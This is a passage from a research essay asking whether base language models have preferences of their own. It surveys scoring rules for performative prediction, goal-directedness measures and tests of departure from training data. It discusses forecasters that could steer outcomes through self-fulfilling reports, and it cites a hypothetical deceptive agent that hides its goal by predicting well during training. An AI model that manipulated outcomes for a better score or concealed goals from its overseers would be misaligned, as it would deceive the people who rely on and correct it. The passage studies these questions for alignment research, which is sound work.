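Oesterheld and colleagues study this problem for any strictly proper score and any way the report might influence the outcome. They call a report a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, as a report of 0.5 does in the bank example.

Their first result is that no strictly proper score solves the problem in general. For every such score and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a pattern of influence in which that fixed point is the only calibrated report but some other report scores better. This is true even if changing the report by one percentage point always changes the chance by less than one point. These patterns are not rare. If the pattern is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the probability that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero, because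 that would require an exact coincidence.

The errors are limited, though. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the best report misses the true chance by at most half the strength of the influence. If changing the printed number from 0 to 1 moves the chance by 0.1, the report is off by no more than 0.05. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and random linear influences, the best report was on average 0.10 from the truth, on a scale where certainty in one outcome is about 1.41 from certainty in another.

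For two outcomes and a known limit on the report's influence, a scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to calibrated, but only by making the stakes very uneven. In one illustration, a human forecaster would have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, some error remains under every proper scoring rule, and for small influences it is at least proportional to the influence. A language model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible tokens, so changing the scoring rule won't make honesty optimal for a model that maximizes its score and can influence what it predicts.

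*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation of yes-or-no outcomes. However, it proposes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

A forecaster could also be perfectly calibrated on every occasion and still steer events by choosing among honest reports. In another version of the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues choose a pattern of influence with three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three reports are honest, since each becomes the correct probability if published. But the expected log score is −0.33 at 0.1 and 0.9, and −0.67 at 0.6, so the forecaster could favour the reports that are easier to get right.

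### What training on fixed text selects for

Suppose the newspaper is currently printing 0.6, so the true chance of a run is 0.58. Should training raise the number or lower it? Raising q slightly has two effects on the expected score. With c for the true chance, the rate of change is

[c/q − (1 − c)/(1 − q)] + 0.8 × [ln q − ln(1 − q)]

At a report of 0.6, the first part, the gain from fitting the report to the chance, is about −0.08. The second part, the gain from moving the chance towards the outcome the report already favours, is about +0.32. Someone who treats the chance as fixed will therefore lower the report towards 0.58, while someone who counts both effects will raise it to about 0.96.

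Training on fixed text uses only the first part. The model's output cannot change the next word, so the 0.8 in the formula becomes 0.

This remains true even if the predictions influence later data. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.9, records how often runs occur at banks like this one, and retrains its model on the records. The true chance was 0.82, so the next model reports 0.82. That report lowers the chance to 0.756, which the model after that reports. The report's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each round, and after ten rounds the report is about 0.54. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and to reports close to fixed points in prediction markets where each trader has little weight.

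When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches, regardless of their scores. In the second bank example, retraining from 0.5 drifts down to 0.1 and retraining from 0.7 drifts up to 0.9, although both fixed points score equally well. The process reaches an honest report without selecting for one that is easy to get right. New language models are in roughly this situation, because their training text includes web pages that older models wrote.

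On fixed text, honest reporters and maximizers of the score do equally well, because a maximizer that can't influence the outcome also does best by being honest. But no training example rewards the second part of the formula, so a mechanism for exploiting it would be extra machinery that wouldn't improve the score. This is a decent reason to expect training to produce a plain predictor, though not a proof that it will.

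Other ways of choosing a model can reward a forecast's influence on the outcome. If a developer releases several forecasting models, lets each influence the outcomes it forecasts, and keeps the one with the best record, the model that prints 0.96 will beat the one that prints 0.5. Reinforcement learning on live forecasts could have the same effect, but training on questions whose answers are already settled would not.

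One outcome that a language model influences very strongly is the next word when a program samples from it. With plain sampling, the chance of "rain" is whatever probability the model gives it. Every report is then a fixed point, including a probability of 1 for "help", and calibration is trivial. A model that wanted a good score on its own output would put all its probability on one word and get a perfect score of zero instead of −1.03. Base models still spread their probability over many words during sampling, as we would expect if the probabilities reflect the training text. This is only moderate evidence against a desire for a good score, since a model with that desire might not recognize its own output.

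### The probability of a word and the probability of an event

The newspaper printed a probability for an event, whereas a language model assigns a probability to a word. These probabilities can differ a lot, even if the word names the event. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that researchers often confuse them.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and a language model has to assign a probability to the word "heads". The best answer depends on who is supposed to be writing the text.

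| What the preceding text implies | Best probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| A witness saw the toss and always reports it faithfully | 0.6 |
| A writer mentions a toss, and writers favour heads | Above 0.6 |
| Someone who knows the bias but missed the toss must guess | Close to 1 |

In the first case, the words have the same probability as the event. In the second, writing habits distort that probability. Wagner and Abend cite work showing that language models tend to call bananas green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. In the third case, a sensible person who wants to be right will say "heads" every time, because guessing tails 40% of the time would make her wrong more often. A model that predicts her well will give the word "heads" a probability close to 1, even though the outcome of the flip is quite uncertain.

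Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that people might want from a model. The completion distribution describes how people would continue a text. The response distribution describes what a good answerer would say, and it assigns nearly all probability to the best answer. The event distribution describes what happens in the world. When asked whether the Earth is flat or round, a model of the general public might answer "flat" a tenth of the time, which would be unacceptable in a reference work.

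If they are right, we can't infer a model's confidence in a fact from its probability of stating it. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, so it may give a probability of 0.95 to an answer that it would describe as only 60% likely to be correct. They therefore think we should expect the gap found by several studies that compare stated confidence with generation probability, or that use generation probability to measure calibration.

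This seems right for assistants, but a little too strong for base models. When a page of exam questions is followed by an official answer key, the person who wrote the key knew the answers and reported them faithfully, like the witness to the coin toss. A base model that can't work out whether the answer is B or C should then divide its probability between the two letters in proportion to how likely each is to be correct. In such text, the word probabilities do reflect something like confidence in the answer.

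Wagner and Abend conclude that asking for an explicit number is the only common use of language models that is aligned with finding an event's probability. They describe this task as a decision over possible distributions, one of which the model returns as its response. Such a report is much closer to an action than a word probability is. The number the model writes is distinct from the probabilities it assigns to answers such as "50%" and "96%".

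A developer can also use reinforcement learning to score the probabilities a model states for events. The model then has options and a payoff, and its own output affects how training changes it. A proper score favours the honest number when the events are already settled. But if the model's forecasts appear in the newspaper before anyone knows what the bank's customers will do, the forecasts can influence those customers, and the score favours "96%".

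## What would make a preference more than a redescription of behaviour

When we construct a utility function from a system's behaviour, we learn nothing new about that behaviour. The claim that a base model has preferences has content only if the model could fail some test for them. Some researchers propose checking whether we can predict a system better by attributing a goal to it. Others ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Many philosophers would also want to find something inside the system that represents an outcome and causes the behaviour.

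### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what things will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about a thing's construction. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict that a thirsty woman will go to the kitchen without knowing anything about her neurons.

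For Dennett, having a desire is little more than being predictable in this way. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes him as claiming, roughly, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well that description fits it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some examples from Dennett. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is easier to use. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The paper adds the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list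 of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

Nobody has a short statement of what a base model wants to happen in the world that would predict its words. Such a statement might make the intentional stance useful here, since the model itself is a huge list of numbers. "It writes what would probably come next" does predict the model's words, but it describes how outputs depend on inputs rather than something the model wants to happen.

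### Agents and devices as rival explanations

Orseau and colleagues choose between stances by calculating whether a system is better described as a device or an agent. They define a device as a function from a system's past inputs and outputs to a probability for each possible next output. A language model fits this definition exactly. They define an agent as having a utility function and a model of its surroundings. It usually takes one of the best available actions, but with probability ε it takes another.

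An observer first gives equal probability to two kinds of explanation, one treating the system as a device and the other treating it as pursuing a goal, and divides each half among many particular devices or goals. By Bayes' rule, the kind under which the observed behaviour was more probable is then the more likely explanation.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could only be to reach a particular balloon. A device reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed hundreds of trillions of different rules. The figures below are the log loss of each kind of explanation over the whole path, so lower is better.

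| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changing from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference between the two losses is the logarithm of the odds. For the straight path it is 6.85, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. For the random moves, the method gives the device explanation a probability of 0.92, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. Both explanations did worse than guessing among four directions, which would have had a loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6.

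Suppose we explain a base model's answers to the drought prompt by saying that it has the goal of writing "rain". An agent with this goal that errs half the time gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its expected loss is 1.04 nats per word, only 0.01 more than the loss of the model's own distribution, so we would need hundreds of samples to tell the agent from the model. But the same goal doesn't explain the model's answers to the bride's prompt, where it writes "sunshine".

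We could say that the model has changed its goal. Orseau and colleagues allow this, but each change at step t adds roughly ln(t + 1) nats to the loss, plus the logarithm of the number of goals. With four goals, a change at step 1,000 adds about 8.3 nats. Assigning a new goal to every text would therefore lower the total loss only if each goal improved the prediction of its text by more than this penalty.

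The result also depends on the prior probabilities, and a natural choice is to give shorter programs more weight. But one program of fixed length can work out what any agent would do, so we can rewrite any agent as a device by adding that program to its description. This limits how much the evidence can favour the agent explanation. A prior that also penalizes slow programs weakens this limit, but the penalty doesn't count the agents' planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty on the length of a utility function, which seems rather arbitrary.

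Some accounts accept that whether a system has preferences depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and treats the intentional stance as optional. It holds that there are usually many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and it questions whether a method that assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents could distinguish them, even in principle.

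### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. It defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of how well we can predict a system by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function.

A utility function doesn't tell us how competently a system will pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. At each level, they take the policy with the most entropy, since it assumes the least about the system. If there is only one choice to make, these are the soft-optimal policies for the utility function:

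π_β(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Z

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and β measures how rational the policy is. It is the inverse of α, the weight on entropy, and a policy with β at zero chooses at random. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of [expected value of ln π_β(a)] − ln(1/n)

Here n is the number of options, and the expected value is over what the system actually does. MEG therefore measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than guessing does. If a mouse can go either towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time, its MEG for getting the cheese is 0.19 nats. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

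We can apply the same definition to the drought prompt, treating the word as the action.

| Utilities of "rain", "clouds", "help" | Best-fitting policy | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's log probabilities | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.069 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.059 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.003 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.044 |

If the utilities are the model's log probabilities, setting β to 1 reproduces the model exactly, so no policy could predict it better. MEG is then ln 3 minus the model's entropy, or about 0.07 nats. A model that always wrote "rain" would score ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options.

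A utility function that values only "help" gets a positive score even though "help" is the word the model writes least. This is because β can be negative, in which case the policy minimizes utility. MacDermott and colleagues also count consistent avoidance as goal-directed, although they mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

If the utilities are a system's own log probabilities, its score is always ln n minus its entropy, so the score measures only how concentrated the distribution is. When a model learns what usually follows "The capital of France is", its score on that prompt rises because it has learned a fact, but it may not have acquired a preference. The triviality problem therefore returns if we allow every possible utility function over a system's own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and write that it "would not be very insightful" to measure a language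 model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text.

### Leaving the text out of the utility function

To avoid merely redescribing behaviour, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" defines utilities over something other than the system's actions, such as where a mouse ends up. The paper proves that its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is zero whenever the system can't affect what the utility depends on. A base model that completes a story about a farmer therefore scores zero for any goal about the weather, whatever probability it gives to "rain".

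The score can be positive once the text has effects. In the irrigation example, suppose the soil is dry half the time and wet the other half, and ends up properly moist only if the program opens the valve when the soil is dry and closes it when the soil is wet. If the model writes the right word 80% of the time, it is in the same position as the mouse that usually goes towards the cheese, and it scores 0.19 nats for keeping the soil moist.

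Now suppose half of the prompts describe an engineer determined to save the crop and half describe a saboteur determined to ruin it, and each succeeds 80% of the time. If utility depends only on the soil, the model scores zero, because over all the prompts the soil ends up moist half the time, as it would if the model wrote at random. If utility can also depend on the prompt, which MacDermott and colleagues allow for systems that follow instructions, the model scores 0.19 again. The two scores make porby's distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences fairly exact.

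*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a small grid in which a program tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind pushes it towards the edge. Raising the rate of random errors from 10% to 90% reduced the MEG score for the environment's own reward from 2.4 to 0.008. A neural network was also used to search for the utility function with the highest score, and that score fell from 26.1 to 0.09. At the 10% error rate, the function found by the search predicted the program's behaviour far better than the environment's reward did.

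Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured an optimal policy for each version. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed. The best utility function from the search scored between 32 and 36 for every goal size, because the program always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this better. With a single goal square, the search reached only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward, so it presumably missed a better function.

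A researcher can run any policy in CliffWorld and see what happens. For a chatbot, that would mean testing policies on its users. The researcher would also have to guess which outcomes to measure, and could get a misleadingly low score by leaving out the one the system pursues.

Vanessa Kosoy proposes a more general restriction in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). The reward must be something the agent could estimate at any moment by doing an experiment, though the experiment might have downsides, rather than a function of what the agent has observed. Such an agent optimizes the state of its environment, not arbitrary features of its own past behaviour. For example, a robot can't have a reward for having twitched left on its third step if no experiment could find a trace of the twitch. The restriction is weaker for text, because a language model's words stay in the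 document, where anybody can check them.

### Why simplicity isn't enough

We could allow every utility function but penalize long ones. Suppose a robot makes a thousand random twitches to the left or right. Listing them takes about 1,000 bits, and so does writing a utility function that rewards exactly that list, so we gain nothing by attributing a goal. If the robot instead finds its way through a large maze to a balloon, "reach the balloon" is much shorter than a list of its turns. Kosoy has suggested a similar measure, in which a contrived utility function as complex as the policy scores near zero. A base model's log probabilities, used as a utility function, would fail this test, because the only way we know to write them down is to include the network.

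However, a description of the robot's turns could include a program for finding routes through mazes, so any comparison of simplicity depends on how we count computation, as it did for agents and devices. A more serious problem is that we don't observe how well a system pursues its goals, and we can't infer this from simplicity.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to know what the person values. The paper models the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because some planner would turn that reward function into it.

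Armstrong and Mindermann show that some very strange explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, so we can't rely on shortness alone to find the correct one. The table applies the strange explanations to a program that always writes "rain".

| Reward | Planner | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the observed policy regardless of reward | It wants nothing, and writes "rain" |
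| 1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Takes the action with the highest reward | It wants exactly what it does |
| −1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Takes the action with the lowest reward | It hates writing "rain", and always does what it hates |

If a reward and planner fit the policy, we can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so the shortest explanation can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Given the policy, we can construct each explanation in the table with a few extra instructions, so none of them is much longer than the shortest one.

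A similar argument applies to sensible explanations. Suppose we explain a woman's behaviour by saying that she values her health and plans fairly well. We can negate both her reward function and her planner. The new explanation is that she values illness but plans so badly that she usually stays healthy. It predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is longer than the ones in the table. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

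One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. This seems fair, because we would have to choose an explanation before we could design a language to make it short.

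A better reply is that Kosoy's measure scores how much a goal helps to explain a policy, and the explanations in the table don't help at all. A reward of zero predicts nothing, and a reward function that lists the observed actions is as long as the policy. But the measure doesn't exclude the explanation that the woman values illness, which is as informative as the sensible one. MEG doesn't exclude it either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the MEG score stays the same when we multiply the utilities by any nonzero number, including −1.

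Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that people have preferences and that we can discover them. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. One such assumption is that people mostly do things that serve their own values. Dennett's intentional stance includes a version of this assumption, because it treats the system as rational.

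We know that people want things, so it is ridiculous to say that a woman who eats well and exercises wants nothing and acts this way anyway. We have less right to assume that a base model wants things, and janus and porby believe roughly that it acts as it does without wanting anything.

### Whether the system would adapt

A system can also do what a goal requires by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They object to Orseau and colleagues' approach partly because it considers only what a system actually does, and so might count the rock as an agent.

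According to Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares on an icy floor. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. By going right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start going left.

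Changing the setup further can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was. This would show that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese, which we couldn't learn just by watching the mouse go right.

The definition also covers retraining. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They likewise count retraining in reinforcement learning as adapting, so the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't one, because it no longer changes after training.

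By this test, a base model with fixed parameters is not an agent. If we count its training as part of the system, the answer depends on which consequences we change. If developers replaced log loss with an improper score that rewarded only correct guesses, training would produce a model that put nearly all its probability on the most likely word, so the whole system adapts to how it is scored. But if a sprinkler turned on whenever the model produced the word "rain", training on the same fixed text would produce the same model. We could therefore say that the model and its training together pursue a low loss, but we would have no reason to say that they pursue rain. If developers instead used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for wet fields, connecting the sprinkler would change what the model learned.

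Fornasiere and colleagues want to use much the same idea to prevent an AI system from acquiring goals. Their requirement, consequence invariance, is that every training update must be the same whatever utility function we assign to the later effects of the system's predictions. This would rule out ordinary reinforcement learning. They think a language model that only models human text can easily become goal-directed through further training, or through a program that uses it to carry out a task.

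Language models also create a difficulty that mice and thermostats don't, because we can tell a model, as we can tell a person, that an action now has a different effect. Suppose we add to the irrigation prompt that someone has swapped the wires, so that writing "open" now closes the valve. A good model of a determined engineer will start writing "close" when the soil is dry, although none of its parameters have changed.

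The method in *Discovering Agents* requires us to label some variables as mechanisms, which determine how other variables affect each other. If we treat the sentence about the wires as describing a mechanism, the model seems to adapt its policy, but if we treat it as more text, the model is a fixed function that follows the same policy with a new input. MacDermott and colleagues raise this as a general objection, showing that the method finds an agent in one description of the mouse and none in another, even though the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model.

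Even if we call this adaptation, the prompt largely determines what kind it is. If the prompt described a saboteur, the model would use the news about the wires to ruin the crop, and if it described an engineer who never listens, the model might keep writing "open". So it seems more natural to say that the engineer adapts, or the model together with its prompt, than that the model alone does.

### Whether something inside represents the outcome

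Many people will feel that these tests overlook what a preference is, which they take to be something in the mind that makes us act. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a simple version of this view, in which people or their brains make decisions using explicit representations of value, and these representations are their values. Research on reinforcement learning suggests there may be two kinds of representation, one of how useful an action is and one of how rewarding an outcome is in itself.

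The view that preferences are inner representations differs from Dennett's on systems that behave identically for different reasons. Two programs might play the same excellent game of Go, one by estimating how likely each position is to lead to a win and the other by looking up every move in an enormous table. We can predict both equally well by assuming that they want to win, so someone who follows Dennett should presumably say that they want it equally. If preferences are inner representations, only the first program could want to win, and most people would probably agree that the second doesn't.

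A follower of Dennett could answer that no such table could exist, and that any real system flexible enough to behave as if it had goals must have a suitable internal structure. A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) partly supports this. It concerns a decision-maker with an optimal policy for every local change to its environment and every mixture of such changes. Under certain assumptions, one can almost always use those policies to reconstruct the causes that affect the decision-maker's utility. A system that adapted this well would therefore have to contain a causal model in some form. But the theorem doesn't show that the system also has a separate representation of how good each outcome is.

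The other side has a problem too, because nothing inside a network marks what a representation stands for. Suppose researchers find a number inside a model that rises with the expected moisture of the soil, and see that the model picks whichever word makes the number highest. They would naturally call this a desire for moist soil, but they could also say that the number represents how bad the outcome is, and that the model perversely picks the worst. Both descriptions fit the same mechanism. The researchers reject the perverse one because they assume, as Dennett does, that systems generally act on their preferences.

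Looking inside the model would still give researchers much better evidence than outputs alone. They could check what makes the number rise, change it directly, and see whether the model's words change as expected. This is also compatible with the intentional stance, since *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses a policy's internal mechanisms but still relies on that stance for its definition. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. They also suggest that understanding a network's algorithms might let researchers identify goals that persist in unfamiliar situations, although they consider this kind of research to be in its infancy.

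A representation of an outcome can affect a base model's output without being the model's preference for that outcome. A model that continues the farmer's story well probably represents his wish for rain, and strengthening that representation would probably make the word "rain" more likely. But because the wish is the farmer's, strengthening its representation in a tragedy might make another month of drought more likely instead. To count as the model's own preference, the representation would have to lead the model to choose words because they bring rain about, even when the text is about someone who wants sunshine. That tendency would probably also make the model's probabilities depart from its training data.

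## Whether models depart systematically from the data they were trained on

If a model wanted rain, and didn't merely predict texts about people who want it, we would expect it to use the word "rain" too often, even in stories about weddings. Each extra use would make its predictions slightly worse, and prediction training works against that. We can therefore test whether a model has a preference of its own by checking whether it consistently gives some kind of text more probability than the data warrant, across unrelated contexts, even though this makes its predictions less accurate.

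A model can fail this test, since one that matched its data exactly would have no excess of anything.

### Measuring the departure

We measure a departure by dividing the model's probability for a word by its probability in the data and taking the logarithm. Suppose the data have the usual probabilities for the drought prompt, but the model gives 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, the distribution that a reward of 1 for "clouds" produced earlier.

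| Word | Data | Model | ln(model/data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rain" | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| "clouds" | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| "help" | 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.42 |

The gap of 1 between "clouds" and the other words again equals the reward. The departure raises the average log loss by about 0.12 nats, from 1.03 to 1.15.

A gain on one prompt is weak evidence, so we have to look for the same gain on other prompts. If the data give "clouds" a probability of 0.05 after the bride's prompt, the same reward would raise it to about 0.13. The natural log-odds of "clouds" against its alternatives should also rise by about 1 in sailors' diaries and insurance claims.

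Any departure from the true distribution raises the expected loss, but the condition about accuracy is still needed because training can remove some errors more easily than others. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by giving its top answer less probability whenever it was 70% confident. They argue that base models shouldn't have errors this easy to correct, because training would already have removed them.

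Correcting the excess of "clouds" is even easier, because the network only has to lower one logit everywhere. On the drought prompt, a small reduction lowers the loss by 0.24 nats per unit of logit, the difference between 0.54 and 0.30. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, a base model shouldn't have a simple preference for a word or a subject. But their argument covers only corrections that the network can learn easily, and it requires training to remove easy errors on each kind of question, not just on average over the corpus.

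### Estimating the data distribution from samples

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text. A fifty-word prompt usually appears in the corpus once or not at all, so we have at most one continuation to compare with the model's probabilities.

We can get around this by pooling many contexts. Suppose we collect 10,000 stories that the model wasn't trained on, from the same sources as its training text. We stop each one before its ending and add up the probabilities that the model gives to a happy ending. If they add up to 5,400 and only 5,000 of the stories end happily, the model's probabilities for happy endings are too high overall. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 400, because if the probabilities were right, the two totals would differ by more than 100 at most about one time in twenty. We could then repeat the count for war stories, romances and fables to see whether the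 model's total is too high in every genre.

Ordinary calibration tests group contexts by how confident the model is, so they can miss a preference. Suppose a model is 70% confident on two sets of questions of equal size. Its answers are good news in one set, where 60% are correct, and bad news in the other, where 80% are correct. The model is right 70% of the time overall, so it passes the calibration test even though it consistently overestimates how likely good news is.

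A more exact method is to create the data distribution ourselves, so that we know every probability exactly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using an artificial language of 1,024 tokens in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the previous 16. They trained 100 small networks from scratch at each of 100 corpus sizes, 10,000 in total, each with its own random starting point and its own sample of text. The networks were large enough to represent the language perfectly.

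They compared the variety of the networks' output with that of the language, measuring the probability that two independent draws give the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the drought prompt, this is 0.38 in the data and 0.42 in the tilted distribution in the table, so two draws from the tilted model match slightly more often than two draws from the data. They also prove that this difference cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the data and the model, so a model with a nearly perfect loss must have nearly the same variety as the data.

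Their experiment doesn't test for preferences, since a network can have the right variety and still favour the wrong words. A researcher could test for them by sampling millions of stories, letters and recipes from an existing language model and training a new network on nothing else. The existing model's probabilities would then be the exact data distribution for every context, and the text would resemble ordinary writing. She could calculate the new network's log ratio for each continuation, group the continuations by subject, and check whether any subject gains probability in every genre. She would also need to repeat the training from several random starting points, because an excess of happy endings in one network would be chance if the next had an excess of unhappy ones.

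### Regular errors without a preference

An error can be systematic and still have nothing to do with preference. Suppose a network's probabilities are 90% the data distribution and 10% an equal split among the options. This kind of smoothing helps when data are scarce. For the drought prompt, it gives the options probabilities of 0.483, 0.303 and 0.213. "Help" gains because it is the rarest word, and rare words gain in every other context too. This excess is systematic and raises the loss, so it seems to pass the test.

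We can separate the two explanations by changing the data. Suppose a researcher prepares one corpus in which 20% of stories end happily and another in which 80% do.

| Share of happy endings in the data | Network with smoothing | Network with a preference for happy endings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 80% | 77% | 83% |

The preference in the last column multiplies the odds of a happy ending by 1.2. In the first corpus, both networks produce too many happy endings, by the same amount. In the second, smoothing makes happy endings too rare and the preference makes them too common.

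Random variation between networks also causes a regular error, as Skobelev and colleagues show. Suppose the true probabilities of two words are 0.5 each, and half of all trained networks learn 0.6 and 0.4 while the other half learn 0.4 and 0.6. On average they are exactly right, but each network repeats itself 52% of the time instead of 50%. So every network is too predictable, although together they favour neither word. For a given context, the full result is

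expected repetition = true repetition + variance + squared bias + 2 × overlap

Variance is how much the probabilities vary from one network to another, and bias is how far their average is from the true probabilities. Overlap is calculated by multiplying each token's true probability by its bias and adding up the results, and it is the only term that can be negative.

In the experiment, networks trained from scratch on the smallest corpora produced text with too much variety, because they hadn't learned which tokens were common. At most other corpus sizes, the text had too little variety. In a second artificial language, Skobelev and colleagues started with a network already trained to favour a fixed set of common tokens, which is rather like giving it a preference. Its output was too repetitive at first, but the variety moved towards the true level as they trained it on more text.

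Architecture can have similar effects. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their explanation is that a network can adjust the total probability of an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach that answer. It often can't do this when the chain of reasoning is long. This explanation doesn't require the network to prefer some answers to others.

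### Preferences that the test would miss

The model that perfectly predicts one woman in every situation does not depart from a corpus of her writing, so its log ratio is zero everywhere. If it has her preferences, as porby's definition implies, the test can't detect them. The test also can't detect the goal of the paperclip agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because the agent predicts well during training in order to keep that goal. A log ratio of zero is therefore evidence only against preferences that are not in the data and that affect the model's predictions of that data.

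The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If developers remove most unhappy endings before training, the model will write happy endings more often than human authors do, but no more often than they appear in its training data.

For some prompts, the training data provide no baseline to compare the model with. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay on treating models as statistical tools, gives the example of asking for a news article from 2030, when the training data contain no such articles. The model might extend the trends in real news, or it might borrow from science fiction. Suppose the first method would mention a drought in 20% of articles and the second in 60%, and the model mentions one in 40%. Its log ratio is 0.69 relative to the first method and −0.41 relative to the second. We could say that the model is drawn to droughts or that it avoids them,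 and we can't tell from the corpus which description is right.

Many requests to chat assistants are a bit like this. If a user asks for a random number, the natural standard seems to be that every number is equally likely. But a model of human text should predict what people write after such a request, and people choose some numbers more often than others.

### What base models do

The evidence on base models comes mostly from studies of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, among other work, for the claim that the probabilities base models assign to next tokens usually match how often those tokens occur. Their own experiments extend this from tokens to the meanings of answers. They sampled many answers to each question and had another language model group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".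 They took the share of samples in the largest group as the tested model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct.

The tests covered models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be calibrated about meaning. This is evidence against any large, general bias in these models' answers. They could still have biases that cancel out, like the one about good and bad news, and we wouldn't expect to find strong preferences in answers to quiz questions.

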